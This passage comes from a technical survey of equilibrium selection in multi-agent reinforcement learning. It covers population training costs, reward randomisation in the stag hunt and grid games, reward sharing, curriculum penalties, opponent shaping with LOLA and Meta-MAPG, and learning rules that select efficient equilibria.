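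CECP's partners were less diverse than those of three other methods. Their Jensen–Shannon score, averaged over five kitchens, was 0.299, against 0.309 for FCP, 0.336 for maximum-entropy training and 0.429 for CoMeDi, which trains partners to follow incompatible conventions. The maximum-entropy pool had a higher average than CECP's but contained two almost identical partners in one kitchen. So these diversity scores do not predict which agent works best with people, although the varied kitchens and the prediction task also contributed to CECP's result. Zhang and colleagues found that removing the prediction task clearly lowered scores with unfamiliar partners.

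Population diversity seems to matter most for performance with the least compatible partner. In *PopGen* (2026), larger populations were more diverse and raised the reward with the least compatible held-out partner, while FCP agents earned no reward with theirs in Overcooked. Results also depend on how the test partners are generated. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) trains with 16 partners of varied style and skill, then tests with 16 new ones from the same procedure. This test may be too easy, since *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) reports that FCP agents do worse when the test partners come from a different procedure.

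Overcooked is a weak test of coordination. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained self-play agents on additional states that unfamiliar partners might create. They concluded that most failures with new partners came from unfamiliar states, not from incompatible conventions. A varied pool may therefore help in Overcooked mainly by exposing the agent to more states.

### What a population costs

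Training $n$ policies in parallel runs takes $n$ times the compute of one run. FCP needs $10^9$ steps for each of its 32 partners, or 32 billion before the final agent starts training. Fast simulators make this more practical. Zhang and colleagues report about 30,000 frames per second on one A100 graphics processor. At that speed, the three billion steps they use per agent take about 28 hours.

PSRO uses most of its computation to train the best responses and fill the payoff table. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes that training the responses takes a lot of data and may still not produce good ones. The table has $K^n$ entries for $n$ players with $K$ policies each, so ten policies per player give 100 entries with two players and 100,000 with five. Each entry requires many simulated games. Lanctot and colleagues' parallel version avoids storing the table by estimating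 the meta-strategies during play, and it trains a fixed number of policies at once. Other variants save training time by starting new responses from earlier ones or by sharing one network among all policies.

League training needs the most computation of these methods. AlphaStar's 12 agents each used 32 of Google's tensor processing units for 44 days, or about 46 years on a single unit, and created almost 900 league members. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt with fewer resources. When the exploiters trained for as many steps as AlphaStar's, one period took more than ten days, and the league gained too few members. With fewer steps, the exploiters were too weak to catch up with the main agent, which kept improving while they started again.

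## Training under randomised rewards

Running the stag hunt many times in parallel rarely helps, because every run has the same payoffs and nearly all end at Hare–Hare. Reward randomisation gives each run different payoffs. A pair of policies that learners almost never reach in the original game may be easy to reach in an altered one. The designer trains one pair of agents in each altered game, scores all the pairs under the original rewards, and keeps the best pair.

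Reward randomisation and payoff regularisation both change what agents maximise. Regularisation adds a small term within one run so that learners settle close to an equilibrium they were already circling. Reward randomisation makes large changes across separate runs, such as deleting a penalty or turning it into a bonus, so that learners end in a different basin of the original game.

### The algorithm

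Tang and colleagues assume that each agent's reward is a weighted sum of a few known features:

$$R_w(s, a_1, a_2; i) = w^\top \phi(s, a_1, a_2; i)$$

Here $\phi$ lists events that matter to agent $i$, such as eating an apple, and $w$ holds the points for each event. Both agents use the same weights. The algorithm, reward-randomised policy gradient (RPG), then works as follows:

1. Draw $N$ weight vectors at random, with every weight between $-C_{\max}$ and $C_{\max}$.
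2. Train a separate pair of policies by policy gradient on each altered game. The states, actions and transitions stay the same.
3. Let every pair play the original game and score it with an evaluation function, such as the sum of the two agents' returns.
4. Take the pair with the highest score, freeze its policies, and train only its critic on the original rewards.
5. Unfreeze the policies and continue training them on the original rewards.

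Step 4 is necessary because the critic has learned to predict returns under the altered rewards. Its predictions are wrong for the original game and would make the first policy updates erratic. Step 5, the fine-tuning, is needed because the best pair may not be an equilibrium of the original game. Noise in the policy gradient may also move the pair to a better equilibrium nearby.

The size of $C_{\max}$ affects how stably the networks train in practice, although multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the best policies unchanged. Tang and colleagues also tried to save computation by training one network that took the weights as input, but training was unstable and the network behaved almost the same way whatever the weights were.

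### Ten draws against hundreds of restarts

In the stag hunt, the weights are the four payoffs. Tang and colleagues draw each payoff uniformly from −1 to 1, and each hunter's starting probability of playing Stag uniformly from 0 to 1. By their Theorem 2, the probability that all $N$ draws fail to produce Stag–Stag is at most $0.6^N$, which is 0.6% for ten draws.

We can check the figure with the earlier notation, in which $a$ is the payoff for Stag–Stag, $d$ for Hare–Hare, $c$ for hunting the stag alone, and $b$ for taking the hare while the partner hunts the stag. Two comparisons decide how a sampled game plays out, and all four combinations are equally likely:

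| Sampled payoffs | Where exact gradients lead | Chance of Stag–Stag |
|---|---|---|
| $a>b$ and $c>d$ | Stag is always better | 100% |
| $a>b$ and $d>c$ | Both hunters choose the same prey | 50% on average |
| $b>a$ and $c>d$ | The hunters choose different prey | 0% |
| $b>a$ and $d>c$ | Hare is always better | 0% |

One draw therefore succeeds with probability 3/8 and fails with probability 5/8, slightly more than the 0.6 in the theorem. The proof uses only the hunters' first gradient steps and assumes that a pair that starts by moving towards Stag will reach it. This assumption fails in the third row, where both hunters may start towards Stag and still end up choosing different actions. The correction makes little difference, because the probability that ten draws all fail is still only 0.9%.

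Reward randomisation needs 10 runs for a 99% chance of finding Stag–Stag. Restarting plain policy gradient in the original game needs 330 runs, because only 1.4% of random starts succeed. The gap widens as the game gets riskier. If a lone stag hunter loses 100 instead of 10, restarting takes thousands of runs, but 10 runs of reward randomisation are still enough because the sampled payoffs do not depend on the original ones.

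Reward randomisation also works when the hunters always start with a near-50% chance of choosing Stag, as neural policies usually do. Restarts then fail every time, but training on a sampled game still leads to Stag–Stag with probability 3/8.

Hunters who have found Stag–Stag keep playing it only if their probabilities of playing Stag add up to more than 1.83 when fine-tuning on the original payoffs begins. Two hunters who each play Stag 90% of the time have a sum of only 1.8, so they drift back to Hare–Hare.

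### Monster-Hunt and Escalation

The theorem covers only one-shot games with two actions. Tang and colleagues tested the method on larger games using PPO, with three random seeds for each experiment.

In Monster-Hunt, two agents move on a 5-by-5 grid with two apples and a monster that always walks towards the nearer agent. Under the original reward weights, an agent earns 2 points for an apple, both agents earn 5 each if they meet the monster together, and an agent who meets it alone loses 2.

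Agents trained on the original rewards learned to eat apples and avoid the monster. RPG reached a clearly higher reward than all six alternatives tested, which included parallel runs, a reward shared between the agents, and three methods that encourage exploration. Its final agents first met each other and then walked to the monster together. RPG also beat plain policy gradient and parallel runs in a version with three agents.

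Fine-tuning was needed to produce the chasing strategy reliably. With weights of 5, 0 and 2, agents often learned a weaker form of cooperation, in which both went to one square and waited for the monster. In some runs the same weights led to the chasing strategy without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the best available pair produced it every time.

In Escalation, one square of the grid is lit. If both agents step on it, each earns 1 point and a neighbouring square lights up. If only one agent steps on it after $L$ joint steps, that agent loses $0.9L$. Cooperating for any number of steps and then leaving together is an equilibrium, and equilibria with longer cooperation give both agents higher rewards.

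Each further step carries more risk for the same gain. Looking one step ahead, an agent should continue only if its partner does so with probability above

$$\frac{0.9L}{1+0.9L}$$

This is 47% after one joint step and 90% after ten. Changing the weights from 1 and −0.9 to 1 and 0 removes the penalty, and agents trained with the new weights learned to cooperate throughout the episode. Cooperating throughout is already the best equilibrium of the original game, so they needed no fine-tuning.

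### Agar.io

Agar.io is an online game in which players steer cells around a dish and grow by eating smaller ones. Tang and colleagues built a simplified version in which two learning agents share the dish with five scripted cells, which flee. The agents catch these cells more easily by surrounding them together. But a cell at least 1.2 times as large as another can eat it, so the smaller agent risks being eaten if it stays close to the larger one.

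An agent earns reward equal to the mass it gains. In the standard setting it also loses reward when it loses mass, but in the aggressive setting it does not. The researchers varied two weights. The first scales the bonus for eating the other learning agent and was originally 1. The second sets how much the agents share their rewards, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and was originally 0.

| Method | Reward, standard setting | Reward, aggressive setting |
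|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient on the original rewards | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| The same with a bonus for unfamiliar states | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Best of several parallel runs | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Best altered weights, before fine-tuning | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| RPG, after fine-tuning | 4.3 | 8.9 |

In the standard setting, training on the altered rewards alone did no better than parallel runs, and the whole advantage came from fine-tuning. The difference between 4.3 and 3.8 is a little over two standard errors with three seeds, so it could be partly due to chance.

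In the aggressive setting, agents can profit from being eaten, because the victim loses no reward and the eater gains. With some reward weights, the smaller agent learned to wait in a corner for its partner to eat it. With others, one agent split into small pieces, the other ate some of them, and later they swapped roles. The final RPG agents combined such sacrifices with joint hunting, which parallel runs on the original rewards never found.

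The aggressive setting also shows that the score measures only what the reward function counts. Agents collect points each time they pass the same mass back and forth, which a designer may not have wanted.

### Why the best weights were far from the original ones

| Game | Original weights | Best altered weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt over ten rounds ($a$, $b$, $c$, $d$) | 4, 3, −50, 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
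| Monster-Hunt (joint catch, apple, lone meeting) | 5, 2, −2 | 5, 0, 2 or 5, 0, 5 |
| Escalation (joint step, length of streak) | 1, −0.9 | 1, 0 |
| Agar.io, standard (eating the partner, sharing) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Agar.io, aggressive (eating the partner, sharing) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the three games listed above Agar.io, the best weights keep the reward for cooperating and remove the loss from trying it alone. In two of these games, they also remove the reward for the safe alternative. With payoffs of 4, 0, 0 and 0, a hunter never does worse by choosing Stag, so the threshold $p^*$ falls from about 98% to zero and every starting point leads to Stag–Stag. Weights close to the originals would leave the threshold high, and learners would end at the usual equilibrium.

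In Monster-Hunt, a bonus for meeting the monster alone makes each agent run towards it regardless of what the other does. The agents then meet it together often enough to learn that a joint catch earns a reward. This behaviour is wrong in the original game, where an agent loses points for meeting the monster alone, but it puts the agents in the right basin of attraction, and fine-tuning corrects the remaining errors.

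In Agar.io, the temptation to eat the partner is an obstacle to cooperation. Fully sharing rewards removes this temptation in the standard setting, where eating the partner gains the pair nothing overall. In the aggressive setting it increases the pair's total reward, so agents with fully shared rewards mostly fed one another and hardly ever hunted together. Removing the bonus for eating the partner worked better. It makes sense to try several reward changes because no single one suits every game.

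### Sharing rewards

Sharing has its own literature. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer give agent $i$ the reward

$$(1-\alpha)\,R_i + \alpha\,R_j$$

where $\alpha = 0$ is a selfish agent and $\alpha = 0.5$ weighs both agents equally. They prove that in any two-action stag hunt, the basin of Stag–Stag grows as either agent's $\alpha$ increases.

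In the running example, a hunter with $\alpha = 0.5$ receives −3.5 whenever the two choose different prey, whichever of them hunts the stag. Leaving the partner alone with the stag now costs 7.5 instead of 1, so the hunter's threshold falls from 11/12 to 3/8. With exact gradients, the effect on the pair is:

| Hunters with $\alpha = 0.5$ | Random starts that reach Stag–Stag | Outcome when both start at 50% |
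|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.4% | Hare–Hare |
| One | 25% | Hare–Hare |
| Both | 72% | Stag–Stag |

A designer who controls only one hunter can raise $\alpha$ further. Above 11/13, or about 0.85, that hunter moves towards Stag whatever its partner does, and the partner eventually follows. Peysakhovich and Lerer advise against values above 0.5, since at those values the agent may accept losses larger than its partner's gain.

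In experiments on grid games and a version of Pong, reward sharing generally made cooperation more likely. One sharing agent was often enough, but it made little difference in a grid stag hunt like Monster-Hunt. The stag chases the nearer agent, and at first that agent usually meets the stag alone and learns to avoid it, even when its reward includes its partner's.

Coordination was harder in larger groups. In a star-shaped network of five agents, making the central agent share rewards could bring the whole group to the better equilibrium. When every agent played with every other, a single agent had little influence. In a game where the lowest effort among five players sets the result for all, coordination stayed poor even when all five shared rewards. Sharing also makes each agent's reward noisier, because it then depends on events the agent barely affects.

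If cooperation is not an equilibrium of the original game, agents abandon it once the sharing stops. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) considers lasting contracts for such games and defines the self-interest level as the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while all still prefer to cooperate. For example, consider a prisoner's dilemma in which both agents get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its victim gets 0. If each agent keeps a share $s$ of its reward and gives the rest to the other, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3 by cooperating and $5s$ by defecting, so it prefers to cooperate only if $s$ is below 60%.

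### Lowering one penalty and restoring it

A designer who already knows which penalty deters the agents can reduce that penalty directly instead of randomising the reward weights. *CURO* (Shi, Liu and Peng, 2022) reduces only the penalty for failed coordination, trains the agents on this easier task, and then continues training on the original one. If that fails, it adds an intermediate task with a larger penalty than the easier task.

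The climbing game shows why this can work. If we replace its two penalties of −30 with 0, exact gradient steps from equal probabilities take the team to A–A, worth 11, rather than to B–B, worth 7. A–A is a strict equilibrium of the original game, so the team stays there after the penalties return, provided both agents are already playing A reliably.

Shi and colleagues combined CURO with QMIX, a Q-learning method that merges the agents' separate value estimates into one for the team. In one test, 16 agents hunted 16 prey on a grid. Three agents had to attack a prey at once, and the team lost 2 points for a failed attack. CURO solved the task, while QMIX alone and two more flexible variants learned nothing useful. On four StarCraft maps with an added penalty for losing units, CURO won nearly every game. Of the other methods, only one variant did so, and only on one map.

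Transferring the trained network to the original task is not always enough. Shi and colleagues warn that the many bad outcomes early in training on that task can quickly ruin a good starting policy. For QMIX, they therefore also keep the stored experience from the easier task, which contains successful joint actions. Removing this experience worsened the results.

PPO-style methods cannot use this safeguard because they learn only from fresh experience. CURO still helped two of them, HAPPO and HATRPO, on simulated robots with a much larger penalty for moving backwards. HATRPO improved on all four robots and HAPPO on most. A pair therefore does not always return to a suboptimal equilibrium during fine-tuning, but these tests do not establish when it will.

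### Switching rewards to find something new

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, drop the requirement to know the reward features. Their method, RSPO, finds policies one after another:

1. Train a policy on the original rewards and store it.
2. Start a new policy. After each episode, compute how likely every stored policy was to take the same actions.
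3. If the episode was unlikely under all of them, train on the game's rewards. Otherwise ignore those rewards and give a bonus for behaving differently from the stored policies it resembles.
4. Store the new policy and repeat.

In Monster-Hunt, RSPO found all four kinds of strategy that the researchers counted within 20 rounds: eating apples, waiting in a corner, waiting at an edge, and chasing the monster. RPG never found the edge strategy, and plain policy gradient with restarts found only apple-eating. In Escalation, RSPO learned in its second round to cooperate throughout the game. On two StarCraft maps, it produced four visibly different winning strategies in four rounds, while restarts produced two.

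RSPO needs its own tuning, because the designer must decide how unlikely an episode has to be to count as new. A bonus for unusual actions alone did not lead to the chasing strategy, because many waiting strategies differ slightly in their actions. Zhou and colleagues had to add a bonus for collecting rewards that the stored policies do not usually collect. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (2023) makes a related criticism of common diversity measures, which compare how often policies visit states or take actions but not how far apart those states are.

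### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work uses randomised rewards mostly to produce varied partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) gives every agent in every run its own random bonus for each event in Overcooked. Frequent events get smaller bonuses so that they do not outweigh rare ones. For example, a pot needs three onions but only one plate, so picking up a plate has a typical bonus of 0.5 and placing an onion 0.15. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) penalises visits to chosen states, which leads agents to cooperate in different and sometimes inferior ways.

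How the weights are drawn makes a large difference. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, used ten weight vectors with six weights each. They trained a group of agents for every vector and let the resulting ten best agents vote on each action. The test partners had trained with other, unknown weights. These are the average rewards in three Overcooked kitchens:

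| How the ten vectors were chosen | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same standard vector ten times | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Uniformly at random | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Proposed by a language model | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Spread evenly over each weight's range | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| Predicted to score well by a small network | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |

Random vectors beat a single vector everywhere, but evenly spread vectors did better still, since random ones can bunch together. Even spreading also needed no extra data. The language model and the small network learned from the results of 41 earlier training runs, so their scores required more data. Powell and colleagues measured cooperation with strangers, which is a different goal from finding the best equilibrium for a pair that trains together.

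Language models can also replace the random search. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) had a model write reward programs and revise them based on which actions the programs favoured and which agent they credited. As in RPG, they chose the final program only by its return on the original task. In a kitchen where one cook must pass ingredients to the other, agents trained with the chosen program scored 87.2, against 65.6 with a hand-written reward and 0 with the task reward alone.

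Urgun and Gungor conclude that who receives a reward matters as much as which actions earn it. When both cooks shared the hand-written bonuses, the team scored 65.6. When only the cook who performed the rewarded action received them, the team scored 0.4, because the other cook had no reason to pass ingredients. RPG uses the same weights for both agents and rewards each agent for its own events, so its search would not vary who receives the bonuses unless the designer made sharing one of the features.

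*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) also uses the abbreviation RPG, but for an unrelated method that produces varied policies without teaching agents to sabotage their own team.

### Where the method could fail

The designer must know which features make up the reward, and those features must include whatever deters the agents. The games of Tang and colleagues had only two to four weights each. If a better equilibrium appeared only when six weights each had the right sign, one draw in 64 would succeed, and ten draws would find it about 15% of the time. Theorem 2 does not cover this case, because it concerns only the four payoffs of a two-action game. The Agar.io experiments also provide little evidence about random search, since they used only four or five weight vectors, all made up of the values 0, 0.5 and 1.

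Scoring is easy when both agents earn the same return at every equilibrium, as they did in these experiments, so the researchers used one agent's return. When the agents' interests differ, two reasonable measures can pick different pairs. A pair can also score highly under the original rewards without being an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, a pair that had learned to cooperate under altered rewards would win the comparison, but fine-tuning would undo the cooperation. A designer can guard against this by fine-tuning several high-scoring pairs, scoring them again, and measuring the Nash gap of the winner.

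Almost all the evidence that reward randomisation leads to better equilibria comes from two-player games with symmetric payoffs and three seeds, and the only larger test is the three-agent Monster-Hunt. The trained population was also less useful as training partners than the headline results suggest. Tang and colleagues trained an agent against a mixture of policies from the population so that it would learn to recognise its opponent. This worked in Monster-Hunt, where the agent caught the monster jointly about 21 times per episode with a cooperative partner and 3 times with one that ate only apples. But in the ten-round stag hunt, it still hunted the stag in 3.6 rounds on average against an opponent that always chose the hare. With the original payoffs, it would lose more than 170 points per episode, whereas always hunting the hare would earn 10.

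## Learners that account for each other's learning

Unlike reward randomisation, opponent shaping changes the learner's gradient and leaves the payoffs unchanged. An ordinary learner computes its gradient as if its partner's policy were fixed, while a shaping learner also accounts for how its own policy will change its partner's next update.

### Differentiating through the partner's next step

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first such method, LOLA. Agent 1 maximises the return it will get after its partner has taken one ordinary gradient step:

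$$J_1(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_2 J_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the agents' policy parameters, and $\eta$ is the partner's assumed step size. For small steps this is roughly $J_1 + (\Delta\theta_2)^\top \nabla_2 J_1$. The partner's step depends on $\theta_1$, so agent 1 can differentiate through it, which gives the first-order LOLA update:

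$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\Big[\nabla_1 J_1 + \eta\,(\nabla_2 J_1)^\top\, \nabla_1\nabla_2 J_2\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the second, $\nabla_2 J_1$ measures how agent 1's return changes with its partner's policy, and $\nabla_1\nabla_2 J_2$ measures how agent 1's policy changes the partner's gradient.

In the stag hunt, hunter 1's ordinary gradient is $12\theta_2 - 11$, and LOLA changes it to

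$$12\theta_2 - 11 + 12\eta\,(2 + 12\theta_1)$$

The extra term always pushes towards Stag, because hunter 1 gains when its partner hunts the stag more often, and the partner's gradient for Stag rises when hunter 1 hunts the stag more often. If both hunters use LOLA, the share of uniform random starts that reach Stag–Stag rises from 1.4% to 8.0% with $\eta = 0.01$ and to 48% with $\eta = 0.05$. If both hunters start with a 50% probability of Stag, they reach Stag–Stag only if $\eta$ exceeds about 0.052, which amounts to assuming that the partner's next step will change its probability of Stag by 26 percentage points.

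LOLA also stops the cycling in matching pennies. In the earlier notation, it adds $-16\eta x$ to the first player's gradient and $-16\eta y$ to the second's. An entropy bonus of strength $4\eta$ gives the same pull towards the middle. Foerster and colleagues tested a repeated version, in which players could respond to the previous round. With exact gradients, LOLA agents ended at the Nash equilibrium in 98.8% of cases and ordinary learners in none.

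### Why reciprocity emerges in the prisoner's dilemma

LOLA is best known for its results in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players each get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, whatever the partner does. This means that in a single-round game, neither player can influence the other's gradient, so LOLA's extra term is zero.

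Repetition changes this, because a player can respond to what its partner did. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability $x$ after its partner cooperated and $y$ after its partner defected, and the partner simply cooperates with probability $q$ every round. The partner's gradient is then

$$\frac{\partial J_2}{\partial q} = \frac{2\gamma\,(x-y) - 1}{1-\gamma}$$

Each time the partner cooperates, it gives up 1 in immediate reward but raises agent 1's chance of cooperating in the next round by $x-y$, which is worth $2\gamma(x-y)$ to the partner. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.96, cooperating increases the partner's return when $x-y$ exceeds 0.52.

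The ordinary gradient lowers both $x$ and $y$, because this partner never retaliates and agent 1 saves 1 whenever it defects. LOLA's extra term raises $x$ and lowers $y$, because a larger $x - y$ makes the partner cooperate more, which benefits agent 1. If $\eta$ is large enough for this term to outweigh the ordinary gradient on $x$, agent 1 moves towards tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move.

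Foerster and colleagues ran 50 training runs in which agents could respond to both players' previous moves. With exact gradients, LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time and averaged −1.06 per round, against 20.8% and −1.98 for ordinary learners. With gradients estimated from play, the LOLA figures were 66.4% and −1.17. A separate comparison with exact gradients paired the two kinds of learner:

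| Pair | First agent's average reward | Second agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA with an ordinary learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Two LOLA learners | −1.04 | −1.04 |

### What LOLA needs to know

The LOLA update requires the partner's parameters, its gradient and its learning rule. Foerster and colleagues showed that an agent without access to the parameters can estimate them from the partner's observed actions. They tested this in a grid game where a player loses 2 points whenever its partner takes a coin of that player's colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour when they used the true parameters, and about 60% when they used estimates.

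LOLA also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. According to *COLA* (2022), the agents then behave "arrogantly", because each expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. The paper adds that LOLA can move agents away from a stable equilibrium that ordinary learning would have kept. *LOQA* (2024) describes the main repairs, which are COLA, which addresses the inconsistent assumptions, and stable opponent shaping, which blends LOLA with a more cautious look-ahead rule that has stronger convergence guarantees.

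A third problem is that LOLA scales poorly to large models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) describes its complexity as quadratic in the number of parameters, which is impractical for a language model. Software can avoid storing the full matrix of second derivatives, but estimates of those derivatives from sampled play remain noisy.

### Shaping first, then cooling

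Shaping can also be a temporary aid that takes learners into a better basin. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, study Meta-MAPG, a 2021 algorithm that differentiates through several future updates by every agent, including the learner itself. For a look-ahead of one update with step size $\alpha$, the chain rule splits agent 1's gradient into three parts:

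$$\underbrace{\nabla_1 J_1'}_{\text{ordinary gradient}} \;+\; \underbrace{\alpha\,(\nabla_1^2 J_1)\,\nabla_1 J_1'}_{\text{own learning}} \;+\; \underbrace{\alpha\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2 J_2)\,\nabla_2 J_1'}_{\text{peer learning}}$$

A prime marks gradients taken at the updated policies. The peer-learning term has the same form as LOLA's correction.

At an equilibrium where every agent's own gradient is zero, $\nabla_1 J_1'$ is zero, so the first two terms vanish. The third contains $\nabla_2 J_1'$, the effect of the partner's policy on agent 1's return, which no agent's learning drives to zero. At the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt, for example, each hunter's gradient is 0, but hunter 1's return would rise by 13 per unit of probability that its partner moved to Stag. Zero-sum games are an exception, because $\nabla_2 J_1$ is the negative of the partner's own gradient and so is also zero.

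Because the peer term persists, it shifts the fixed points of learning by an amount roughly proportional to its strength $\lambda$. In the stag hunt, LOLA with $\eta = 0.01$ moves the mixed equilibrium from 91.7% to 80.1%, which enlarges the good equilibrium's basin of attraction. In other games, the shift could leave agents at a point that is not an equilibrium of the original game. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore propose to "shape then cool", where agents train with the peer term until a chosen time and the designer then removes it or shrinks it quickly. If the policies are close enough to a stable equilibrium by then, the local convergence result of Giannou and colleagues applies again and the policies converge to that equilibrium.

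The paper also proves that the peer term enlarges the region around an equilibrium in which convergence is guaranteed, provided that the term pulls towards the equilibrium when learners are near it. Shcherbinin and colleagues check this condition only indirectly, by comparing the first peer correction with the direction of mutual cooperation at 441 starting points in a tabular stag hunt. The average cosine between the two is 0.83, where 1 means the same direction.

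From these starting points, ordinary policy gradient reached cooperation 27.0% of the time and Meta-MAPG 42.6%. Another test used 100 paired random seeds to separate the terms:

| Update | Cooperation, stag hunt | Cooperation, iterated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning term only | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning term only | 42% | 32% |
| With both | 42% | 37% |

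The own-learning term had no effect in either game. In the stag hunt, the 95% intervals for the cooperative shares of 27% and 42% overlap, but two other checks support the difference. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 5 increased the cooperative share from 29.8% to 62.8%. With ordinary gradient steps of matching size, the share was 27.2%, so larger steps do not explain the gain.

The case for cooling rests on theory, since it made no measurable difference in the stag hunt, where 41.25% of runs cooperated with constant shaping and 42.5% with cooling. This is expected because the target there is a pair of deterministic policies, and the peer term fades near them anyway under the sigmoid policies that the experiment appears to use.

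The results with neural networks are noisy and do not establish a benefit. In an Overcooked kitchen where neither cook can make soup alone, the peer-only version averaged 4.77 and independent PPO averaged 3.10. But the median was zero for every method, and nearly all of the peer-only average came from one seed that scored 117. The other 24 seeds averaged about 0.1. The version with cooling never learned the task. In the remaining environments, all methods did about equally well or badly.

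### Learning rules that select an efficient equilibrium

LOLA and Meta-MAPG make a good equilibrium more likely, but other learning rules aim to select one directly. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024; revised January 2026) builds on rules that game theorists designed for one-shot games. A critic estimates the return of every joint action in every state, and in each state the actor applies one of these rules to the estimates as if they were payoffs. The rule's selection properties then carry over to the whole Markov game.

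A rule by Marden and colleagues gives each agent a mood, either content or discontented. A content agent nearly always repeats its action and stays content as long as nothing changes. After a change, it becomes content with probability $\epsilon^{1-r}$, where $r$ is its reward on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon$ is a small noise level, and discontented otherwise. Discontented agents act at random, so low rewards tend to restart the search, and joint actions with a high total reward last longest.

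Zhang and colleagues compared Marden and colleagues' rule with log-linear learning on a two-stage stag hunt, in which each hunter gets 3.75 if both hunt the stag throughout and 1 if both hunt the hare. Over 100 runs of 10,000 iterations, log-linear learning concentrated on Hare, while Marden and colleagues' rule concentrated on Stag. The proofs cover only the long run as the noise goes to zero, and give no convergence rate. For rules that select efficient outcomes, they also assume that agents' payoffs are interdependent in every state. Every agent must observe the others' actions and store a value for each joint action, so the method loses much of the scalability of decentralised learning.

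In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, agents send one-bit messages instead of observing each other's actions. They try out deterministic joint policies uniformly at random. After evaluating a joint policy, each agent may send a "content" bit only if it could not gain more than its tolerance by deviating, and it then does so with a probability that rises exponentially with its return. The agents can therefore all send the bit only for approximate equilibria, and they are most likely to do so for the one with the highest welfare. They count how often this happens for each joint policy and commit to the one with the highest count.

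In the stag hunt, suppose each hunter is content with probability $0.5^{\,4-u}$ at an equilibrium where its payoff is $u$. Both are always content at Stag–Stag, but only one time in 64 at Hare–Hare, regardless of the size of Stag–Stag's basin. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the expected welfare lost relative to the best equilibrium grows only logarithmically with time, apart from approximation errors.

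The difficulty is the number of policies to try. With two agents, two actions and ten states, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, deterministic joint policies, and each agent has to estimate its return and its best response for each one it tries. The guarantee also relies on agents signalling honestly, because an agent that preferred a less efficient equilibrium could withhold its bit.

Pareto actor-critic works with neural networks. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for no-conflict games, in which the same outcomes are best for every agent. Each actor updates as if the others would choose whatever is best for it:

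$$\pi_{-i}^{+} \in \arg\max_{a_{-i}} Q_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

In the stag hunt, an agent that scores each of its actions by a critic's highest estimate over the partner's actions gives Stag 4 and Hare 3. These scores do not depend on how the partner actually plays, so the gradient always points to Stag. The methods against relative overgeneralisation are optimistic in the same way, but they take the maximum over the agent's own samples instead of a critic's estimates of joint actions. Lucky rewards should therefore mislead the agent less when its critic has learned average returns.

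The method reached the best equilibrium in all 21 distinct two-by-two no-conflict games and in three larger matrix games. It was also the only one of eight algorithms to solve all three of the paper's high-dimensional tasks. But training is centralised and searches over joint actions, which takes a lot of computation for large teams. A graph-based approximation that needs less computation came second in the tests. Its optimistic assumption also fails when interests conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent does best by defecting while its partner cooperates, so two optimistic agents would both defect.

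| Method | What learning requires | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | The partner's parameters, or an estimate, and its learning rule | No general guarantee |
| Meta-MAPG with cooling | The same, for several future updates | Convergence if the agents are near a stable equilibrium when cooling starts |
| Zhang and colleagues' framework | Everyone's actions and a value for each joint action | Efficient play in the long run as noise vanishes, with a suitable rule |
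| Single-bit feedback | The state, the agent's own reward and one bit from each agent | Logarithmic expected loss under mild conditions |
| Pareto actor-critic | A joint-action critic during training | No proof of convergence for neural networks |

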